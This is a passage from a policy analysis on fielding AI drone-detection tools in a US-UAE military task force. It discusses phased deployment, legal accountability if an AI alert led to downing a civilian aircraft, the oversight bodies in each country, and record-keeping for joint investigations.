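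It would make sense for the task force to field warning tools early, after running them silently for a few weeks, and to keep the old procedures as a backup. Guards need to know that a drone may be present even when there is no alert, or they may watch less carefully than before. The task force should test tools that help choose targets much more fully before fielding them, even in wartime.

### Who could hold the unit to account

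If American engineers trained a detector and an Emirati battery acting on its alert shot down a light civilian aircraft, the Emirati commander would answer for the decision to fire, and his government for the conduct of its forces. American responsibility is less clear. Under widely accepted rules on state responsibility, a country that helps another commit an unlawful act can be responsible if it knew the circumstances. The United States would therefore be in a much weaker position if its testers had found that the detector confused light aircraft with drones and kept this to themselves than if nobody had known.

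American commanders can investigate and discipline their own staff, and the Pentagon's inspector general, GAO and committees of Congress can examine the programme. They would have less power over Emirati staff and files. Trump's June memorandum makes commanders accountable for AI, but that passage concerns civil liberties and Americans' privacy, not mistaken attacks abroad.

The UAE has fewer independent checks than the United States. Its president commands the armed forces, and its parliament, the Federal National Council, is mainly advisory. A victim's family would also struggle to sue in the United States, where the law bars most claims arising from combat or events abroad. Neither country has joined the International Criminal Court, but the court can sometimes try their nationals for crimes committed in a member state.

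Any investigation would depend on records of each alert, so the team should save the sensor data, the model's version and score, the alarm threshold, and what the operator saw and did. Without the version number, investigators could spend weeks testing a newer model that no longer makes the mistake. Each country should keep a full copy of the records, because a government that held the only one could withhold it after an embarrassing error. The memorandum of understanding could require these records and copies, as well as a joint inquiry after any serious accident. It could also give either side the right to switch off a shared tool at once.
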